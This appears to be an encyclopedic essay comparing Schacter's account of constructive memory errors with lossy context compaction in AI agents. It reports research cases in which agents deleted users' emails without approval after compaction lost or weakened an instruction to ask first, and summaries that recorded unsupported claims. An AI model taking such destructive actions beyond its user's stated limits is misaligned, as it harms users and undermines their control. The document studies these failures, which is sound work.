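# Adaptive constructive memory and whether lossy compaction in AI agents is functional

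## What constructive memory and context compaction are

Constructive memory rebuilds the past from stored fragments and general knowledge instead of replaying a record. In context compaction, usually just called "compaction", an AI agent replaces the accumulated history of its work with a shorter version, in most systems a summary written by a language model. Both processes lose information and sometimes fill the gap with something that never happened. Psychologists call such a mismatch between memory and event a memory distortion. Daniel Schacter, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that many distortions are by-products of processes that benefit people. Whether a similar argument applies to compaction depends a good deal on how each process works.

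### Remembering as reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett set out the constructive view in *Remembering* (1932). He argued that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction or construction" rather than an exact reproduction of the past. Schacter takes this phrase as his starting point in *Adaptive constructive processes and the future of memory* (2012). The reconstruction relies on what Bartlett called a schema, an active organization of a person's past reactions and experiences. For example, someone who has heard many folk tales has a sense of how they go, and uses it to understand a new one and to retell it later. Psychologists today often use "schema" to mean a knowledge structure in the head that stores information. Wagoner points out in *The Constructive Mind* that Bartlett was trying to get away from that view, and meant something people use to meet present needs.

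His best-known experiment used a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". Two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet a war party in canoes. One joins it, is hit in the fighting without feeling pain, and realizes that his companions are ghosts. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett had people in Cambridge read the story twice, write it out from memory after about 15 minutes, and write it out again at growing intervals, in one case ten years later.

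*Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes how the retellings changed in a consistent direction. Seal hunting became fishing, and more than half the participants had turned the canoes into boats by their second attempt. Place names changed and then disappeared. Participants either left out whatever seemed strange or explained it, so that the "something black" became the dying man's breath or his soul. Bartlett called adding such explanations rationalization. Participants were sometimes aware of doing it, but not always, as when they changed seal hunting to fishing.

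Bartlett published no statistics, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his result. Bergman and Roediger did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), testing participants after 15 minutes, a week and, for those they could still reach, six months. As time passed, participants forgot more of the story, and a growing share of what they wrote was distorted. The effect is therefore real, but easy to overstate. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that neither his data nor his theory implies that memory is inherently unreliable. One of Bartlett's twenty participants could still recall the story's proper names after ten years.

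A variant of the experiment, called serial reproduction, more closely resembles what happens in a long-running agent. Each participant reads only the previous participant's version and passes on a new one. In one chain, the "something black" became a black thing, then a soul that fled black from the mouth, then a spirit, and by the last version it had disappeared. *Bartlett revisited* compares the two procedures using word lists. People who repeatedly recalled the same list remembered about as many of its words each time, but chains of people lost words at every link. Related words that had never been on the list persisted equally well under both procedures, so they made up a growing share of the words recalled in the chains.

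Psychology's distinction between episodic and semantic memory also matters for what agents keep. Episodic memory is memory for particular events at particular times and places, while semantic memory is general knowledge, including the meanings of words. In an example from *Context Size and Set Size Effects*, knowing that the German for "dog" is "Hund" is semantic, and remembering the lesson in which one learned it is episodic. The same article notes that the two can blur, since a person may retell a childhood event so often that it becomes a fact they simply know. Endel Tulving proposed the distinction in 1972, mainly as a convenience. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reports that he disclaimed any deep belief that the two were separate systems. It concludes that both are constructive and depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain.

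### How an agent works and why its history grows

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its general knowledge is stored in its weights, which are numbers set during training that ordinarily stay fixed while the model is in use. Any other information it uses must fit in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It produces an action, such as a search or a command, and receives an observation, such as a page of results. Software then appends both to the context and calls the model again. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the context just before step *t* as

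*h*ₜ = (*I*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *I* is the system prompt and the task instruction, each *a* is an action and each *o* an observation. The full record of a run is its trajectory. In a loose way the weights do the job of semantic memory and the context that of episodic memory. The analogy breaks down at an important point, since nothing in the run changes the weights. Once an event leaves the context, the model has no faint trace of it to fall back on, unless the software has kept a copy somewhere that the agent can look.

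The context only gets longer, so a task that involves hundreds of files or web pages will eventually fill the window. Before that happens, models become less accurate as their context grows, even when everything relevant is still in it. This effect is known as context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites measured drops of 14% to 85% and describes compaction as more a routine part of long runs than a last resort at the limit.

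### One compaction, step by step

Compaction usually starts when the context reaches a set number of tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one version that developers run in their own software and another that runs on its servers. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives a default threshold of 100,000 tokens for the first, and its *Compaction* listed a default of 150,000 and a minimum of 50,000 for the second. Other tools set the threshold as a percentage of the context window. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's agent-testing software, sets it at 90%, as does Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*. Developers can also request a summary whenever they choose, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends where the option is available.

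The software then adds a summarizing prompt to the history and calls a model, often the agent's own. The model and prompt together are the summarizer. Prompts differ in what they mention. Anthropic's default for developers' own software has five headings: the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps, and context to preserve. It explicitly includes the user's constraints and any promises to the user. The default for Anthropic's servers is a short paragraph that calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention constraints.

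Next the summary takes the history's place. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, with *m*ₜ for the summary, the new context is

*h̃*ₜ = (*I*, *m*ₜ, last *k* actions and observations)

so the original instruction and the most recent steps survive word for word, and the summary stands in for everything between. Their experiments used *k* = 1. Not every system is so careful with the instruction. Anthropic's version for developers' own software replaces the entire message history, which leaves the user's original request only as the summarizer's paraphrase of it. The example in its documentation goes from nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000.

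The agent then continues, treating the summary as its history. The older messages may still exist. In UK AISI's software, compaction changes only what the model receives, and the full record stays on file. But the model does not see that record, which makes errors hard to catch. Chen and colleagues stress that a summarizer has to guess what the agent will need later, and that every later step depends on that guess. An agent working from a faulty summary behaves consistently with the fault. In the researchers' web-browsing runs, 97% of the errors first appeared in the first step after compaction, but they could see this only by comparing the run with one that had continued on the uncompacted history.

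A long task may need several compactions. At the second, the summarizer usually works from the first summary plus whatever has happened since, so the earliest events reach the third context as a summary of a summary. This closely resembles Bartlett's chain, except that his first participant wrote from memory, while the first summarizer works from the complete text. UK AISI's software departs from the usual practice by detecting an existing summary and summarizing only the material after it.

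### Clearing and note-taking

Two other techniques, clearing and trimming, often run alongside summarizing and fail differently from it. Clearing deletes material by rule, so it can lose a fact but not alter one. Anthropic's implementation removes the oldest tool results first, keeps the three most recent by default, and leaves a placeholder for each result it removes. It also keeps the record of the tool call unless the developer chooses otherwise, so the agent can see that it read a certain file and can read it again. Trimming is blunter and drops the oldest messages entirely. UK AISI's default keeps 80% of messages.

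The other technique is to save notes to files outside the context. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, an agent writes down what it learns and reads it back when needed, even in later sessions. The software can warn the agent to save notes shortly before it clears or summarizes any of the context. Users can write such files too. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes instruction files that carry a user's standing rules into each new session. A saved file is not reworded each time the context fills up, though a note can be wrong and an agent may never open it.

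Users cannot always inspect the summaries. For example, OpenAI's servers return an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward but isn't meant for people to read, so a user cannot check what it left out.

### An invented example

Suppose a small museum keeps its catalogue in three spreadsheets, and a curator asks an agent to merge them into one database. The run below is made up and much shorter than a real one.

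1. The curator sets the task. She adds that the agent must ask her before it deletes any record, and that she wants a list of overdue loans once the merge is complete.
2. The agent looks for duplicate records by title. This fails because 140 prints share the title "Untitled", so it switches to accession numbers, the unique numbers that museums give their objects.
3. The new search turns up 61 suspected duplicate pairs. The agent checks 20 of them. Nineteen are duplicates, and one turns out to be two different vases with a mistyped number.
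4. The curator mentions that the oldest spreadsheet puts the day before the month. The other two put the month first.
5. The agent imports the oldest spreadsheet and one of the others.

At this point the context reaches its threshold, and the summarizer produces the following:

> The task is to merge three catalogue spreadsheets into one database. I have imported two. I learned that titles can't identify duplicates, because many works share one, so I need to use accession numbers. I have found 61 duplicate pairs. Dates put the day first. The remaining steps are to import the last spreadsheet, remove the duplicates and report to the curator.

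The summary keeps the task, the progress, the next step and the lesson about titles. The lesson is now in a more useful form, since the agent needs the rule and not the 140 prints called "Untitled". The summary drops the instruction to ask before deleting, the promised list of loans and the two vases. It also turns 61 suspected pairs, only a third of which the agent had checked, into 61 duplicates. Finally, it turns a remark about one spreadsheet into a rule for all of them, so an object that arrived on April 7 will be entered in the database under July 4.

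Nothing in the text looks wrong, but an agent that follows it will delete a record of a real vase without asking anyone, because an instruction is missing. A real agent deleted emails from its user's inbox after compaction had lost a similar instruction.

Chen and colleagues report similar cases from actual runs. In one, the user wanted calls to a function removed from one file and left alone in another, but the summary turned this into an instruction to remove them everywhere, and the code broke. In another, the summary left out the correct answer from a list of three candidates. Omissions made up roughly 90% of the failures they found. This suggests that omissions like the dropped vase are more typical than inventions like the date rule, though they tested two fairly small open models and the proportion may differ for the strongest agents of late 2026.

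### Defect, price or benefit

Bartlett wrote that "it is not at all important" for memory to be exact, in a passage that *What I remember* reproduces. Anthropic is more guarded about compaction, which it lists as poorly suited to tasks that depend on precise recall of early details. Accuracy also fell in a test by Jiang and colleagues, where a small model answered 49.2% of web-research questions correctly with a 128,000-token window and no compaction, but 40.7% with compaction and a window a quarter of the size. Training the summarizer by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good outcomes) may narrow that gap.

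The loss may be a defect, a trade-off or a benefit, and the answer can differ from line to line of a summary. The curator's instruction to ask before deleting takes up about ten words, and if a better summary of the same length would have kept it, its loss is a defect. If any summary that short has to leave out something the agent will later need, the loss is a trade-off, and one can ask whether the shorter context is worth it. The loss is a benefit only if the agent works better without the detail, which is fairly plausible for the 140 prints but hard to believe for the curator's instruction.

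## Schacter's argument that memory errors come from useful processes

Schacter's defence of human memory also centres on whether a lost detail is a defect, a trade-off or a benefit, and the people he disagrees with include AI researchers. In 1989 the psychologists J. R. Anderson and R. Milson wrote that whenever they discussed human memory as a model for AI, somebody objected to building "something so unreliable" into a system. Schacter (1999) quotes this remark in *The Seven Sins of Memory* and rejects the objection. He divides memory's failures into seven kinds and argues that all of them, forgetting as well as distortion, are by-products of useful processes.

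By 2012, Schacter was calling the processes that produce memory errors adaptive constructive processes. They serve useful functions in memory and thought but "produce distortions, errors, or illusions as a consequence of doing so". He compares them to the processes behind visual illusions and to the rules of thumb people use to judge probabilities, which usually work but occasionally lead to serious errors.

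"Adaptive" here means beneficial, and in 2012 Schacter explicitly made no claim about evolutionary origins. He was more willing to speculate in 1999, when he suggested that gradual forgetting might be an adaptation in the strict sense, a trait that natural selection produced because it helped people reproduce. He suggested that confusion about where a memory came from was probably a side effect, and compared such side effects to spandrels, the leftover spaces between the arches of a building. The 2012 claim is easier to support because it only requires that a process help people today.

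### The steps of the argument

Schacter does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A certain process in memory does something useful, such as bringing a memory up to date.
2. In doing so, the same process produces a certain kind of error.
3. The benefit is worth the errors.
4. So these errors do not show that memory is badly designed.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that people could not have the benefit with far fewer errors. If a small change would remove the errors and keep the benefit, the errors are a defect, however useful the process is. In 1999 Schacter drew here on James McClelland's analysis of neural networks, computer models loosely based on the brain. These models generalize by accumulating the effects of many experiences, and McClelland called the resulting distortions "an inherent by-product". That may well be true of such models, but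 experiments are needed to find out whether it is true of people.

Schacter's argument is meant to establish that memory errors are by-products of useful processes. This useful-process claim is easy to confuse with two others. In one experiment, people spent about ten minutes in an office and later recalled objects that offices usually contain but that this one did not. Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques (2011), in *Memory distortion*, point out that knowing what usually goes together helps people predict what they will find in a place. If so, the false recall is a by-product of a process worth having. The useful-error claim is stronger, and would be true if wrongly remembering the objects itself did people some good. The budget claim would be true if memory had no room for everything in the office, and filling in the rest from general knowledge was the best anyone could do with the room available.

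In *The seven sins of memory: an update* (2021), Schacter acknowledges that his argument had little experimental support when he published his book on the subject in 2001, and that he had relied on theoretical analyses of what memory is for. Most of the evidence researchers have found since concerns three kinds of error.

### Misinformation and updating

In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident in which the car stopped at a stop sign. They later asked some of the participants what the car did after it passed the yield sign. Those participants were more likely than the others to say they had seen a yield sign. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Schacter and colleagues explain it as a side effect of updating, because a memory system that takes in relevant new information will sometimes take in information that is wrong.

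Two experiments in their review looked at the updating more closely. Hupbach and colleagues had people learn a set of objects and then, two days later, a second set. Some participants were reminded of the first set just before they learned the second. After two more days, everyone tried to recall the first set, and those who had been reminded mixed in more objects from the second. Objects from the first set did not get mixed into the second. If people had simply confused the two occasions, the mistakes should have gone in both directions. The reminder seems instead to have opened the old memory to additions.

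Edelson and colleagues showed people a film in a group and tested them individually three days later. Four days after that, the participants answered questions again in a brain scanner, alongside answers attributed to their fellow viewers. Some of these answers were made up, and participants got questions wrong that they had previously got right. Some errors persisted even after the researchers explained that the answers had been random. These errors had involved more activity in the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, than the errors participants later corrected.

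Both results fit the claim that memory errors come from useful processes, since they link the error to the normal process of adding to a memory. Neither experiment measured a benefit, though one is plausible because everyone sometimes needs to revise memories. A direct test would measure whether people who accept more false corrections also accept more true ones.

### The word-list illusion and abstraction

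Gist-based errors occur when people remember the general sense of something and wrongly accept a new item that fits it. The standard way to produce them is the DRM procedure, named after James Deese, who devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995. Participants study a list of around 15 words, such as "candy", "sour", "sugar", "bitter" and "tooth", which are all associated with a word that is not on the list. Researchers call this missing word, here "sweet", the critical lure. After several lists, participants either recall as many words as they can or take a recognition test that mixes studied words with the lures and unrelated new words.

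Schacter reports that Roediger and McDermott's participants accepted 65% to 80% of the lures on recognition tests, about the same rate as for words they had studied. They were as confident about the lures as about the studied words, and as likely to say that they specifically remembered encountering them rather than just finding them familiar.

False recall, where people have to produce the word themselves, varies considerably from list to list. Stadler and colleagues tested 36 lists, and *Data from "A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM False Memory"* gives their rates for the 20 most effective, including 65% for "window", 61% for "sleep" and 54% for "sweet". Warning people about the lures in advance reduces the illusion but does not eliminate it, according to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, and the false memories can last for weeks or months.

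Schacter attributes the error to people retaining the theme of the list, which "sweet" fits. The ability to extract a theme also helps people sort things into categories and apply what they have learned to new cases. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* discusses a related point from the philosopher Sarah Robins, that people make the DRM error only because they have retained something about the list. She contrasts this with memories that experimenters plant by suggestion. In the best-known case, 7 of 24 adults "recalled" something about being lost in a shopping mall as children, after reading a false account attributed to a relative. The event had not happened, so they could not have retained anything from it.

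Several findings connect gist-based errors with healthy memory. Schacter and colleagues note that people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes make fewer of these errors than other people, which is hard to explain if the errors are a sign of damage. Brain activity is also similar in true and false recognition. In an experiment with shapes, the similarity appeared when people wrongly accepted a shape resembling one they had studied, but not when they wrongly accepted an unrelated one, presumably by guessing. When a region of the left prefrontal cortex is more active during study, people later correctly recognize more studied items and falsely recognize more unstudied ones. Earlier research had linked that region to processing meaning, which helps people remember things for longer.

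That last finding is fairly good evidence for the useful-process claim, because the same activity comes before both the benefit and the error. It doesn't support the useful-error claim, which requires that someone benefit from wrongly remembering "sweet". Some experiments with word puzzles suggest that people can benefit from such errors.

Schacter and colleagues also make the budget claim, suggesting that gist saves storage because a compact record can leave out details that nobody will need later. Their own review contains evidence against this. In one experiment, people looked at 2,896 pictures for three seconds each and could still distinguish a bread box with the loaf inside from the same box with the loaf beside it. In another, Guerin and colleagues showed people three pictures at a time and asked them to pick the one they had studied or reject all three. When one picture resembled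 a studied picture and the other two were unrelated, people often chose the similar one. When the studied picture was also present, they overwhelmingly chose correctly. The detail was still in memory, but people needed to see the original to retrieve it. So a shortage of storage does not explain this error, though a limit on what people can retrieve might. A compacted agent, by contrast, does not retain the details it leaves out.

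It is less clear whether people could generalize as well without the errors. The errors do seem partly avoidable. Showing a picture with each word lowers false recognition, apparently because people expect to remember a picture with any word they studied and reject words for which they don't.

In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested whether false memory is a by-product of generalization. Their 202 participants studied five lists of ten words, at two seconds a word. After each list they did arithmetic for two and a half minutes and then had 45 seconds to type the words they remembered. On average they recalled 38.7 of the 50 words and 2.13 of the five lures, which were related words that had not been on the lists. They also took four tests of generalization, such as sorting new cartoon animals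 into categories they had learned, and four tests of memory for detail, such as matching the exact color of an object.

People who generalized better recalled slightly fewer lures (r = −0.15), whereas they should have recalled more if false recall were a by-product of generalizing well. After Warner and colleagues controlled for memory for detail, generalization was unrelated to false recall, although it was associated with remembering more of the real words. The researchers had predicted the opposite, which makes the result more convincing.

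The study counts against any simple trade-off between generalizing well and being accurate, but it compares different people, so a trade-off could still exist within a single act of remembering. Carpenter and Schacter found such a trade-off in participants who learned about overlapping events, one linking A with B and another linking B with C, and then had to infer that A goes with C. Participants were more likely to mix up the contexts of the two events when they inferred this correctly than when they got it wrong. Warner and colleagues add that the confusion appeared only after participants had been tested on the inference, so studying overlapping events alone did not cause it. This is probably the best evidence for step 2 of the argument, since combining the events seems to have produced both the right answer and the mistake.

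### Imagining the future

People who imagine an event sometimes come to believe that it happened, an effect known as imagination inflation. Mazzoni and Memon asked people in Britain to imagine a nurse taking a skin sample from their little finger, a procedure that nobody in Britain performs. About 30% developed a false memory of it, four times the rate among people who had only read about it.

The usual explanation is that people fail to keep track of which events they experienced and which they imagined. Schacter accepts that this plays a key role, but he thinks the similarities between memory and imagination also matter. In 2007 he and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which holds that remembering and imagining use much the same stored information and processes. Episodic memory supplies pieces of past events, which people recombine into events that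 might happen to them. This lets them try out a plan without acting on it. Because the future rarely repeats the past exactly, pieces are more useful for this than a fixed recording would be. The drawback is that people sometimes combine the pieces wrongly or mistake an imagined event for a real one.

Much of the evidence comes from brain imaging. When people remember past events and when they imagine future ones, they use many of the same regions, including the hippocampus and parts of the medial prefrontal and parietal cortex. Older adults describe both their pasts and their imagined futures in less detail than young adults do. Some people with amnesia, including the patients known as K.C. and D.B., could neither recall their own past nor imagine their future.

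The evidence from amnesia is mixed. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, discuss a patient, P01, who could imagine future events normally despite severe amnesia and the loss of half the volume of both hippocampi. The case shows that someone can lose most of their memory for events and still imagine new ones. It does not refute the hypothesis, because P01 kept some recognition memory and the remaining hippocampal tissue was active in scans. *The Hippocampus* points out that other patients have trouble imagining coherent scenes even when the scenes are not set in the future, which suggests that the shared ability may have more to do with constructing scenes than with planning ahead. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* adds that the hypothesis does not explain why people with hippocampal damage are so bad at finding their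 way around.

Shared brain regions could explain why people confuse memory with imagination, but they do not show that sharing them is beneficial, and they are only indirect evidence about the errors. In an interview for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Putting Together the Puzzle of Adaptive Constructive Memory* (2019), Schacter said that he and Addis had no direct evidence at first that flexible recombination causes memory errors. The inference experiments with Carpenter provided some direct evidence.

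Separate evidence suggests that imagining the future helps people. In one experiment, participants who pictured themselves spending money in a pub at a later date became more willing to wait for a larger sum, for example $70 in 90 days instead of $50 now. Imagining when and where they will do something also makes people more likely to remember to do it.

Schacter concedes, however, that people's simulations of the future are often wrong. This complicates his argument, because these simulations are supposed to be the benefit that justifies memory errors. People misjudge how happy future events will make them. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson attribute this to people imagining an event's most striking features instead of its most likely ones, leaving out details that turn out to matter, focusing on the beginning and ignoring the setting. People also underestimate how long tasks will take,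 sometimes because they misremember how long the last one took. Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more probable. Before the 1976 US presidential election, people who imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning became more likely to predict that candidate's victory.

Schacter replies that simulations help when they include the critical features of the situation to come. He cites an experiment by Shelley Taylor and colleagues in which some students imagined studying for an upcoming exam and others imagined how good they would feel about a high grade. Those who imagined studying started earlier, studied longer and got better grades. In a related experiment, students who imagined the steps of a project were less likely to underestimate how long it would take.

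This answer is reasonable, but it makes the benefit conditional. A simulation helps if it contains what will matter later, which the person has to judge beforehand. Much the same is true of a compaction summary.

### Distortion and poorer functioning

Schacter also cites evidence linking memory distortion to other problems. Distortion is more common in people prone to dissociation (disruptions in consciousness, such as feeling detached from oneself) and in people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Zhu and colleagues found that people with lower intelligence were more susceptible to misinformation. Frontal lobe damage also makes distortions more frequent.

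Schacter and colleagues respond by distinguishing the errors of a normal memory system from those of a damaged one, such as the false memories some people produce after a brain injury. They also rely on the finding that amnesia reduces gist-based errors. This response answers the point about brain damage better than the point about intelligence, since a person of below-average intelligence does not have a damaged memory system.

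Schacter's 1999 article provides the basis for a better answer. He suggests that the frontal lobes help people check what the medial temporal lobes bring to mind. On this view, a false memory occurs when one process produces a plausible candidate and a check fails to reject it. That would explain why medial temporal damage lowers false recognition while frontal damage raises it. It might also explain the results on intelligence, if some people are better at checking than others.

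This answer makes the argument more modest. The process that brings "sweet" to mind may be useful, but people who accept the word have also failed to catch a mistake, and that failure need not benefit anyone. Remembering detail also doesn't appear to make people worse at generalizing. In the study by Warner and colleagues, people with better memory for detail tended to generalize better (r = 0.66). Memory errors may still come from useful processes, but that doesn't justify errors that better checking would have prevented.

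### When a false memory helps

The philosopher Jordi Fernández (2014) raises a different kind of challenge in *What are the benefits of memory distortion?* He distinguishes two benefits a memory can have. The benefit is epistemic if the memory gives someone knowledge of the past, or at least a justified belief about it, and adaptive if the memory helps them achieve a goal. A memory can have one benefit without the other. For example, someone with a very poor memory for timetables may seem to remember that the bus comes at ten, happen to be right, and get to a meeting on time. The memory was useful, but it didn't give them a good reason to believe that the bus comes at ten.

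Fernández then looks for distorted memories with an adaptive benefit. In one of his cases, a driver remembers a crash as a passer-by would have seen it, with his unshaven face at the wheel. The memory distorts his experience because he never saw the crash from outside. People tend to report fewer feelings when they remember events from an outside view, which may make a traumatic memory easier to bear.

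Fernández's other case is deliberately far-fetched. A small child sees his uncle beat his mother and later forgets it. As an adult, he is hostile to the uncle and distressed that he cannot understand why. If he acquired a false memory of the uncle abusing him, his hostility would make sense to him. Fernández acknowledges that false memories of abuse have ruined lives, and claims only that such a memory could conceivably serve a purpose.

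He argues that in both cases memory has failed at one of its functions, preserving what people learned through experience, but succeeded at another, building a coherent story of their lives. He thinks memory must have both functions. If it were only supposed to produce a coherent story, people could not know their own past by remembering it, even when their memory was working properly. If it were only supposed to preserve information, we could not explain why some distorted memories meet people's needs so well.

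It follows that a memory can help the person who has it even if the faculty that produced it malfunctioned in one respect. Showing that an error does some good therefore does not show that nothing went wrong. Schacter does not need that inference, because his main claim is that certain processes are beneficial overall. Schacter and colleagues accept that updating has bad consequences when the source of a memory matters, as it does for an eyewitness.

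But "beneficial" covers both of Fernández's categories, and the difference affects what the evidence can show. Someone who remembers that a list was about sweet things has learned something true, even if they are wrong about one word. Someone who remembers their past as worse than it was, so that their present self looks better by comparison, may gain only self-esteem. Schacter and colleagues mention research on this second kind of memory, which is among the clearer support for the claim that errors are useful, because the inaccuracy itself makes the person feel better. The claim may not extend much further, since Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett considered a range of mistaken beliefs held by healthy people and concluded that only unrealistically positive views of oneself were adaptations in the strict evolutionary sense.

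Fernández also holds that a memory is beneficial only relative to a particular goal. Remembering a trauma as an outside observer would see it may bring relief now but damage the person's self-image in the long run. Goals can also conflict after compaction. The museum agent's summary helped with the merge but did not help meet the curator's wish to be consulted.

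## The seven sins of memory applied to compacted agents

Schacter calls his seven kinds of memory error "sins". Three are kinds of forgetting, three are distortions, and the seventh is remembering something one would rather forget. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on this list to ask which human memory effects language models reproduce. Compacted agents differ slightly because their errors mostly arise in text that one model call writes and the next one reads. Each sin still has a nearest equivalent in these agents, but Schacter's defence carries over only if the agent's error both resembles the human one and comes from a process that benefits the agent.

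| Sin | In people | Closest failure in a compacted agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transience | Memories become harder to retrieve over time | Details thin out over successive summaries | Partial |
| Absent-mindedness | A lapse of attention stops people storing something, or recalling it when they need it | The agent has an instruction but does not act on it at the right moment | Partial |
| Blocking | A stored memory temporarily will not come to mind | The agent never reopens a saved file | Poor |
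| Misattribution | People assign a memory to the wrong source | The summarizer records an inference as an observation | Good |
| Suggestibility | Other people's suggestions become memories | Text from an outside source enters memory as fact | Good |
| Bias | Present knowledge, beliefs and feelings reshape the past | The summarizer rewrites the past to suit the current plan | Plausible, untested |
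| Persistence | Unwanted memories keep returning | A stale or wrong item carries over | Poor |

The categories overlap. In *Memory Sins in Applied Settings*, Schacter (2022) gives the example of people who remember a route badly after following satellite navigation, which probably involves both transience and absent-mindedness.

### Forgetting

People usually forget more as time passes, but some forget much less. In his 2021 update, Schacter describes a study of 30 people with an exceptional memory for their own lives. They recalled no more than other people about events a day or a week old, but significantly more about events from a month, a year or ten years earlier. They also go over their past repeatedly, which probably helps because repeated recall slows forgetting. The useful process behind transience clears out information that is no longer current, such as an old phone number or where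 one parked yesterday.

Agents show a similar pattern. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, one of which banned internet use. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first, while the general pattern survives. The effect of repetition also has a parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that most summarizers kept a larger share of the instructions in real coding runs than of the instructions the researchers had inserted into other histories. In some of the real runs, the agent had restated the instruction while working.

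However, the gradual decline is partly an effect of averaging. In a single run, a rule usually disappears in one step, and nothing fades between compactions. Human memories also weaken when people don't retrieve them, whereas a summarizer has to guess all at once what the agent will need. A ban on using the internet may still matter even if it doesn't come up for hours. Repeated rewriting can also distort memories as well as remove them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that lessons models kept revising became distorted, for example into overly general rules, more than they faded.

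Absent-mindedness covers both failing to take something in and failing to recall it at the right moment. Schacter's starkest example is parents who forget that a baby is in the back of a hot car. Typically, their routine has changed, they are preoccupied and acting automatically, and nothing reminds them of the baby. Schacter defends the underlying process, selective attention. People store detail mainly about what they attend to, which lets them do routine things automatically without filling their memory with trivia. The Russian mnemonist Shereshevski remembered so many details that he struggled to think abstractly.

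An agent is absent-minded in this sense only if it ignores an instruction that is still available to it. Most compaction failures don't qualify, because the summary has lost the instruction. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is a better match. Their agent was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The researchers restated this instruction immediately after compaction, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. It had not done so in any session before compaction. Something about working from the summary seems to have weakened the instruction's effect, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent gained anything from the lapse.

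Blocking is the failure behind the feeling that a word is on the tip of one's tongue. Researchers can produce a mild form of it with the think/no-think procedure, in which people learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try not to think of the second. Later they recall slightly fewer of the words they tried not to think of than of words from pairs they did not see in that phase. Some laboratories failed to replicate this, but Schacter cites combined analyses that support a modest effect. He argues that such inhibition is useful because otherwise every related memory would come to mind at once.

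The nearest equivalent in an agent is a saved file that it does not open. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. Agents did no better with this than with ordinary summaries, and one older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse, scoring about 0.24 instead of 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers. The agents may not have needed the file, since much of their progress was already on disk in their own work. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents short lessons linked to records of the runs that produced them. The agents opened those records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

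An agent's failure to open the file is closer to absent-mindedness than to blocking. In blocking, a person searches for a word on the tip of their tongue and fails to find it. The agent would find what is in the file if it opened it, so it is more like someone who doesn't think to check their diary.

### Distortion

Schacter's update describes déjà vu as a form of misattribution. Anne Cleary and colleagues produced it in virtual reality by showing people a new scene with the same layout as one they had visited before. The layout felt familiar, but people could not tell why, and some became convinced they knew what would happen next. Schacter traces many misattributions to poor memory for sources. People seldom need to know exactly where they learned something, so keeping every such detail would take a lot of storage for little benefit.

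Summaries lose sources too. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with the compaction prompt of the open-source agent OpenClaw while doing everyday tasks in simulated apps. They divided the summaries into 26,881 entries, and another model judged whether each had a basis in a tool's output or the previous summary. The share without a basis was 3.4% for exact identifiers such as account numbers, 21.0% for decisions, 67.7% for remaining tasks and 86.1% for pending requests from the user.

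The last two figures look worse than they are. The user's original instructions did not count as a source, so an entry that correctly repeated a request could still count as unsupported. The judge also erred towards calling entries unsupported. A plan can also be absent from the tool output without being false. Of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agents, 21 include instructions to write down decisions or next steps, so the summarizer is supposed to write more than a record of what happened.

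The failed runs are stronger evidence. Min and Chen traced 35 of them to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 the agent was following a particular summary entry when it took that action. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and another three contradicted a tool output. Removing unsupported entries also raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the benchmark and model, which suggests that the entries were causing some of the failures.

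Misattribution is a good match because the agent, like the person, can't easily tell that the source is wrong. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) argue in *Beyond Compaction* that prose summaries erase the links between an output, the conclusion drawn from it and the action that followed, and that the resulting errors can't be detected from the summary alone. They don't measure how often this happens. The developers of the Hermes agent have responded by putting a notice above each summary telling the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

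Suggestibility is similar, except that the false information comes from somebody else. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter used visualization and social pressure to try to persuade students that they had committed a crime as teenagers, and reported that 70% developed a false memory of it. Kimberley Wade and colleagues later re-scored the data and found that only 25% to 30% seemed to remember the crime, while many of the others had accepted that it happened and speculated about the details. Schacter ties suggestibility partly to poor memory for where information came from and partly to updating.

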